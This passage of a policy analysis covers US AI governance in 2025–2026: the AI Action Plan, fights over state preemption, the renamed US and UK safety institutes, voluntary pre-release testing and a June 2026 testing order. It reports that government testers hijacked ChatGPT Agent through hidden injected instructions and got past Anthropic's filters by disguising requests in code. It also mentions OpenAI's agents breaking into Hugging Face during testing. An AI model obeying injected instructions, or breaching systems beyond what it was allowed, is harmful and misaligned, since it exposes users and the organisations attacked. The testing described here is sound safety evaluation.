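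The companies got less than they had asked for on state laws. The administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether any of those rules interfered with the commission's work. It also said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. Preempting state laws required Congress to act, as did the liability protection OpenAI wanted, which the Plan left out. The U.S. Senate's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) records a hearing on the Plan on 10 September and written questions for Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office.

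The companies agreed most about testing, and the administration granted most of the requests they had in common. It kept the safety institute under its new name, CAISI, and the Plan assigned the institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. CAISI would also examine Chinese models for hidden weaknesses and political bias, much as OpenAI had suggested. But the Plan contains no condition under which tests would become compulsory, so it left out the main point on which Anthropic differed from the others.

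The Plan came closer to Anthropic's requests on some smaller points. Anthropic had asked for channels through which companies and intelligence agencies could share information about threats, like the centres that already exist for critical infrastructure, and the Plan called for an AI centre of this kind. Anthropic had also wanted better official statistics on how AI affects jobs, and the Plan included work on that. On chips, the administration promised stronger enforcement and suggested location checks to find out whether chips had moved to another country.

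The administration was less consistent on Nvidia's H20 chip. It restricted sales to China in April, as Anthropic had asked, but told Nvidia a little over a week before publishing the Plan that it would allow them again. In May it had also announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, which removed the basis for OpenAI's three tiers. OpenAI still got the general idea behind them, because the Plan and one of the orders set up a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Meta got official support for open models. The Plan didn't address copyright, on which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked for help, though Trump said on the day it was published that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article they learned from.

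The Plan's strictest safety measure was probably its proposal to require research institutions with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This could make it harder to turn an AI model's advice into a biological weapon, but the new duties would fall on laboratories and their suppliers, not on AI companies.

### The section on international diplomacy

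In the Plan's international section, the administration listed several bodies that had worked on AI governance, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The list also included ICANN, which manages internet domain names and which Altman had suggested a year earlier as a possible model for AI. The administration complained that too many such efforts had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

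Under the Plan, the State and Commerce Departments were to use America's position in these organisations to argue for innovation and American values and against authoritarian influence. This is close to Google's request that the government promote American approaches at the OECD and elsewhere. The Plan doesn't include Google's proposal for home-government testing. It also has no arrangement for countries to accept one another's tests and no international inspector.

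The administration was much more demanding about chips. It wanted allies to adopt export controls like its own and not to sell China what American companies couldn't. If they sold it anyway, the United States could respond with tariffs or with a rule that lets it restrict foreign goods made with American technology. So the government was willing to press other countries into common rules and punish those that broke them, but it didn't want to use that pressure to get models tested.

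The matches between the submissions and the Plan don't prove that the companies wrote American policy. The administration had announced its general aims in January, and several of the companies' requests repeated them. When a request went against the administration's preferences, as with mandatory tests or lasting limits on the H20, the company usually didn't get what it asked for.

### How the companies responded

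The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from companies and trade groups. In it, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has helped fund, called the Plan "a giant leap forward". Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* describes a wider range of reactions. Meta welcomed the Plan's support for investment, and IBM's chief executive praised its emphasis on open innovation. More than 100 civil society and academic groups signed an alternative, the People's AI Action Plan. The Partnership, a nonprofit with members from companies and civil society, also found it unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations.

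OpenAI was still pleased with the Plan in October, when it wrote again to the White House science office. OpenAI (2025) welcomed the Plan's recognition that America's lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy", and asked for much more electricity.

Anthropic gave the most mixed response of the large developers. On the day of publication, it welcomed the plan's support for testing and infrastructure and noted that many of the recommendations resembled its own. It also criticised the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and asked for a national standard that would legally require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices. It said it would oppose attempts to stop states from passing their own laws until there was such a standard.

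## Federal preemption and the dispute over state AI laws

In 2025, the rules most likely to bind American AI developers at home came from the states. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and no international body had power over them. The EU's AI Act covered models sold in Europe, but companies that wanted to avoid new legal duties in the United States mainly had to watch the state legislatures.

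A state can regulate any company that does business there. Few developers would give up their customers in California to avoid writing a safety plan, and most frontier companies have their headquarters in the state. A strict California law could therefore have almost the same effect as a national one.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and protect employees who raised concerns. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke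 the rules. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, which made the bill much milder in that respect than the licensing Altman had asked for in 2023.

OpenAI still opposed the bill, preferring federal rules, and told Wiener that it could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill covered companies that did business in the state, wherever they were based. He agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one.

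Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Meta warned that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Eight of Governor Newsom's fellow Democrats in Congress asked him to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*.

Anthropic asked for changes to the California bill in July and got several of them. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, called it a tough decision but said California should probably pass the bill.

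The legislature passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller, specialised one could be just as dangerous. Compute thresholds usually have this weakness. He then asked a group of academics to advise him on a better approach.

### Altman's answers in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, two years after he had asked senators to license his own industry. Press coverage of the hearing focused on his use of the word "disastrous". The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows the question he was answering.

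Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, had just criticised SB 1047 and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the legislature had passed it. He then asked Altman how harmful it would be to the AI race if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." He said AI companies depend on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that rules holding them back on any of these would lead people to use better products from elsewhere.

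Altman was rejecting government approval before release, not every kind of safety test. But the licences he had asked for in 2023 were a form of prior approval, and he did not repeat to Cruz his earlier argument that approval made sense above some high threshold. Cruz's question was also loaded, because neither SB 1047 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models required a government to approve a model before its release.

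Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked the witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards. Altman answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Brad Smith of Microsoft said yes, as did the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave.

This disagreement was narrower than it sounds. Cantwell meant technical standards like those that let computers exchange web pages, and Smith explained that industry usually writes such standards before NIST adopts them. Altman later said he was "totally fine" with a government body adopting standards once the industry had worked them out, but he worried about setting them too early.

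Smith also agreed with Cruz about prior approval, and added that the same caution should apply "at state levels". But he argued that the United States needed some rules of its own as a model to win over other countries. It had never passed a national privacy law, he said, while Europe had passed privacy laws twice, and most sizeable American companies now follow the European rules at home because it is more efficient. He wanted laws that would let countries recognise one another's rules.

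Altman seemed less opposed to regulation in two other exchanges than in the quotation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with "50 different sets of regulation" would be very difficult, and that he could accept one federal framework with a "light touch". Lummis asked if any other witnesses disagreed with him about the patchwork, and none did.

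### The ten-year moratorium

Within a week of the hearing, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

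The moratorium was harder to pass in the Senate because its sponsors had put it in a budget bill. Such a bill can pass there with a simple majority, but its provisions must deal mainly with federal money. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money.

In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to support the moratorium on state AI laws. In March, OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in exchange for taking part in federal testing. The moratorium would have given every developer that relief without requiring anything in return.

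Amodei argued against the ten-year ban on state AI laws in the New York Times on 5 June. He sympathised with the worry about conflicting state laws, but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy. He proposed a federal law that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test those models and reduce their risks. He was open to having this law replace state rules.

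Newsom signed SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, in September 2025. Under the House version of the moratorium on state AI laws, California couldn't have enforced SB 53 until July 2035, whether or not Congress had passed a federal AI law by then.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee, which has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and protected some state laws, but withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

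Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost, and many senators who objected to it would have accepted a federal law that imposed real duties. Supporters tried again to pass preemption through the annual defence bill at the end of the year but failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

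### OpenAI's letter and SB 53

With the moratorium gone, the companies again had to deal with California's government. On 12 August 2025, Lehane wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf and asked for "harmonized" regulation. He proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if it had either signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or made a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI.

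The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, bring in outside evaluators and report incidents. A voluntary agreement with CAISI might involve only testing, on terms the company could negotiate, yet under OpenAI's proposal California would have accepted either as proof of compliance. Still, OpenAI had agreed the month before to sign the code and was prepared to follow it, and its proposal would have given a European framework a small measure of international recognition.

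Wiener's new bill, SB 53, dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement and, in the last rounds of amendment, outside audits. It requires:

- developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and follow it;
- a published report on each new frontier model when the developer releases it;
- notice to the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
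- protection for whistleblowers.

Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the bill mostly required its competitors to do what it already did. Endorsing it therefore required less of Anthropic than supporting SB 1047, though that doesn't make the endorsement insincere.

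Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The law lets the state accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. This gave OpenAI part of what it had asked for, and the company welcomed it as a path towards harmonising state and federal rules.

### Money for the elections

In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supported a single national approach to AI and opposed candidates who backed strict state rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety bill.

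Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of it from their own money, not OpenAI's. Meta set up separate committees for state elections, starting with $20 million in California. In early 2026, the New York Times put Meta's total commitment at $65 million.

Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes broad preemption. By then, Meta and Leading the Future had together committed about nine times as much. Spending on this scale can make legislators hesitate to sponsor a bill even if it never changes an election result.

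### The December 2025 order

After Congress had twice failed to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge those laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to part of the federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state rules.

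None of this cancelled a state law. To overturn one, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier safety. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument throughout the dispute.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission gave the administration another way to challenge state AI laws when it asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. No court had settled the question by late November.

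Political pressure worked faster than litigation. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier safety bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53, and it cleared a House committee with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

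xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, legislators replaced it with a weaker law based on notice requirements.

### State laws and federal bills in 2026

Other states continued to enact AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had asked him to veto it. By September, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, counted frontier safety laws in California, New York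 and Illinois.

Proposals in Congress began to include federal duties. On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models.

In return, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire licensed auditors every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The revenue threshold, reporting deadline and definition of catastrophic risk all match those in California's SB 53. The audit requirement is stricter than anything in SB 53 and closer to what Altman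 asked for in 2023.

Unions and consumer groups objected to the draft, and 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. In July the drafters split the proposal into separate bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which would also bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

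A federal law can override state law in more than one way. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report an incident and a state requires a report within 72 hours. If the federal rule is a ceiling, as it is for the July bill's three areas, the state couldn't impose its shorter deadline. If the federal rule is a floor, the state's deadline would stand because it is stricter, and only weaker state rules would be overridden. If the federal law didn't address the question, courts would usually strike down the state rule only if a company couldn't obey both laws or if the state rule interfered with what Congress intended. The first ground wouldn't apply here, because a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

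On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the change. But the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, so she may not need his support in the new Congress.

The main proposals compare as follows.

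| Proposal | State rules it would affect | Federal duties for developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all AI laws, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits and loss of funding | None | In force, with no decisive court ruling |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Split into separate bills |
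| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, with lighter duties for smaller developers | No floor vote |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Similar, with more incident reporting and checks on AI that builds AI | Full text unpublished |

### One rulebook or fifty

Most arguments for preemption are about cost. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. This projected revenue has little to do with laws like SB 53, which require a few very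 rich companies to publish safety plans.

Different deadlines are also a small problem for companies of this size, because they can follow the strictest one everywhere. Contradictory rules are worse. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also said that the costs fall hardest on small businesses. He is probably right about AI laws in general, but frontier safety laws mostly exempt small businesses.

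There is also a democratic objection to state AI laws. If every company follows the strictest state's rules, California legislators are in effect writing the rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. Congress is the natural place to settle a question that affects the whole country.

The best argument for preempting state laws on frontier models is national security. States have no nuclear weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies, and a state office may be a poor place to keep a report about a model that can help build a biological weapon. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agreed at the debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Also, only the federal government can make treaties, so state laws could never be the American part of an international inspection system.

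But these are arguments for a federal safety law, and a ban on state laws doesn't create one. Until Congress writes its own rules, blocking state laws leaves only developers' own promises. The three-year freeze in the June draft was less open to this criticism because it came with audits and penalties, though Fiefia still called three years "a lifetime in AI". The federal duties in that draft would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

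Banning state safety rules without a federal standard to replace them would also have mattered abroad. Smith told the Senate in 2025 that the United States needed laws that other countries could recognise, and such a ban would have left it with no safety rules for them to recognise.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position on state laws changed during 2026. In April it supported a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm and warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. In August, a month after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it asked California to add rules to SB 53, including a duty to warn organisations whose security an AI model had breached during testing. One expert questioned OpenAI's motives in Fortune (2026),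 as Vance had questioned the motives of incumbents that ask for safety rules in his Paris remarks.

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He had asked the White House for a "purely voluntary" arrangement 18 months earlier. He now wanted Congress, before it adjourned, to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and he didn't want them used to restrict open models.

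Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills that were waiting for Newsom's signature. They covered:

- independent organisations that assess AI risks;
- standards for AI auditors;
- protections for children who use companion chatbots;
- screening by companies that make synthetic DNA.

He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He encouraged states to pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt nationally, a strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In March 2025, the company had seen the states' activity as part of the problem.

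The new position is much nearer to Altman's requests of 2023, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compares it to the European rules that Brussels had just agreed to weaken. OpenAI still does not call for licensing. Lehane said that governments should agree on when development should slow or stop, but he didn't ask for an American agency with the power to block a release.

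He also left open whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Trahan's floor would give OpenAI the national rules it asked for in September, but not the protection from state laws it asked for in 2025, because California could still add stricter rules.

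## Voluntary testing and the renaming of the US and UK safety institutes

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law that requires companies to give government testers access to unreleased models, and California's SB 53 doesn't require it either. American and British officials have examined frontier models before release only when the developers agreed. In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked the White House for more of this testing. That year, both governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes that do it.

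### How a voluntary test works

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute had already tested a Claude model before its launch that June, and the two institutes had agreed in April to work together. A test usually goes like this:

1. The company and the institute sign an agreement that covers access and confidentiality. The company can withdraw from it.
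2. The company hands over the model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model is able to do, and not just how reliably it refuses.
3. The testers check for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. In the United States, experts from other agencies can join through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some tests can take place in classified settings.
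4. The testers report to the company and to other parts of their own government. The public sees only what the company or the institute publishes.
5. If the testers find a danger, the company decides whether to fix it, delay the release or go ahead.

CAISI described the access and the classified settings in an announcement. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that the public has still not seen.

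In late 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Of 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 18 and the best older model solved 14. The testers also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and in most cases they succeeded. They published the Claude report four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The release was probably not reckless, because the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous without its safeguards. But the agreement would have let Anthropic release a more dangerous model in the same way.

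OpenAI and Anthropic described later tests in September 2025. CAISI's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI's engineers had thought other protections made the flaws useless, but the testers combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

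Testers also got past Anthropic's filters by disguising harmful requests in code, a method that worked for many kinds of request. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because blocking that one disguise would not have stopped others.

The companies chose what to include in these accounts, but the findings are specific and not very flattering, so the accounts are good evidence that outside testers catch problems developers miss. They are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that was expensive to act on, since a repair that takes a day costs almost nothing compared with holding back a finished model for six months.

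### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

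The UK institute's remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* overstated the change by reporting that the institute would also drop "the risks of AI" to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also promised that the institute would test models wherever they came from, whether or not the public could download them.

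The institute had worked on most of these issues under its old name. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, says the institute was founded to tackle dangers like AI-made chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Computer Weekly that the focus "from the start has been on security". That is mostly right, although the institute's first plans in 2023 also included research on social harms such as bias and misinformation.

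On the same day, Kyle's department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services. Dario Amodei said AI could "transform how governments serve their citizens". The agreement had little to do with testing, but it creates a possible conflict of interest, because the department that hopes to use Anthropic's models also runs the institute that tests them. The institute's later work for Anthropic doesn't suggest that it became lenient.

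### The US institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the renamed body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

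He gave the renamed centre these tasks:

- help industry write voluntary standards, and develop guidance on the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess American and foreign models, how widely people adopt foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
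- look for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models;
- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and work for American dominance of international standards.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main role as "more or less the same". That is true of the first two tasks, which the old institute already had. The task of resisting foreign regulation was new, and it makes the centre's results harder for other governments to rely on. Under Google's home-government proposal, British or European regulators would have been asked to trust an office instructed to argue against their rules.

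OpenAI had suggested in March that the government reimagine the US safety institute, and Anthropic had asked it to preserve the institute. Lutnick's plan gave each company part of what it wanted. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept its existing agreements, and became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. Both companies kept working with the renamed centre and described the tests as a success in their September accounts.

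### What changed besides the names

The remits before and after the renamings compare as follows.

| Work | US institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 | UK institute, 2024 | UK AISI, from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control over AI | Part of a broad safety mission | Not on the task list | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and social harms | Part of the mission | Only political bias, mainly in Chinese models | Some research | No |
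| Foreign models | Little work | A main task | Open to any model | Open to any model |
| Foreign regulation | No role | Argues against it | No role | No role |
| Power over developers | None | None | None | None |

The UK institute's stated remit changed little, apart from dropping social harms and adding crime. The US institute's remit changed more. Both remits still included testing unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, the work that matters most for frontier oversight.

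The US institute's published work changed more clearly than its remit. Its main reports in 2024 were about American models, while CAISI's best-known reports since then have rated Chinese ones. CAISI continued to test American models in private. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, leaving Meta as the only main American developer without one. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

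CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If it had spent all three years' money on its 40 or so evaluations, each would have received at most about $750,000, with nothing left for standards or research. Representative Jay Obernolte has a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it could use more money, partly because the people it needs can earn much more in industry.

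Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that were classified or that the companies left out, but a company has little reason to omit the American findings while publishing the British ones.

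The Trump administration also intervened in the centre directly. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May, the Commerce Department took the details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI and the British institute later released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the ban can't have been complete.

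None of this required renaming the institute, and the administration did most of it about a year later. Lutnick's original list of tasks would have allowed a well-funded centre that published its results.

### The international network

The old US institute had also led an attempt to connect the national testing bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In a pilot exercise, several members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to learn how to get comparable results.

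Almost any form of international oversight requires comparable test results. If testers in Tokyo and London get different results for the same model, neither government can safely rely on the other's findings. But the network had no authority to inspect a company, and its members didn't promise to accept one another's findings.

American interest then weakened. The US delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 did not include the institute's staff. In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. The new name also dropped "safety", but the members kept working on how to test models, which had been the network's most useful activity from the start. The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

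The US and UK have taken joint testing further than the group of ten countries has, as the joint reports on o1 and Kimi K3 show. A company that already works with both institutes gets something close to an international test, though no international body can require one.

### The executive order of June 2026

The administration asked for more testing in 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of the model, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software. This alarmed federal officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order on testing in May, but dropped the plan because he worried that it would weaken America's lead over China. That draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, while the order he signed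 on 2 June allows up to 30.

The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
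3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order places the access window before the first outside partners get the model, so officials might see a model well before the public does. Press reports described the window as 30 days before public release. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still be within the framework. It also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

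The trigger is also limited to cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone culture a virus wouldn't qualify. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The order gives CAISI no role, although its parent agency must be consulted, and the NSA decides which models count.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he also said the order should apply only to large jumps in cyber capability, not to every new version of a model. Under the 90-day draft, a developer that releases a major model every three months would have been under government review almost continuously. A 30-day review can overlap with the company's own final checks.

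Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026). The order did not impose any duty that any of them had opposed.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it, and that outsiders did not know whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished the next day.

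Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a test of hacking ability would show attackers which skills officials worry about, and developers could train for it. But publishing the rules on how long access lasts, who can see the results and how a company leaves the programme would not help attackers.

### Altman's request to Congress

Sam Altman visited Washington days after Trump signed the order. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing, along with more scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged lawmakers to reject any rule requiring developers to get federal approval before a launch. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* attributes this account to people familiar with his message. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called their meeting productive and spoke of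 a "light touch" framework.

OpenAI had moved further from its March 2025 position than the visit suggests. On the day of the order, it published a paper calling for a binding national framework that included mandatory tests by CAISI before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

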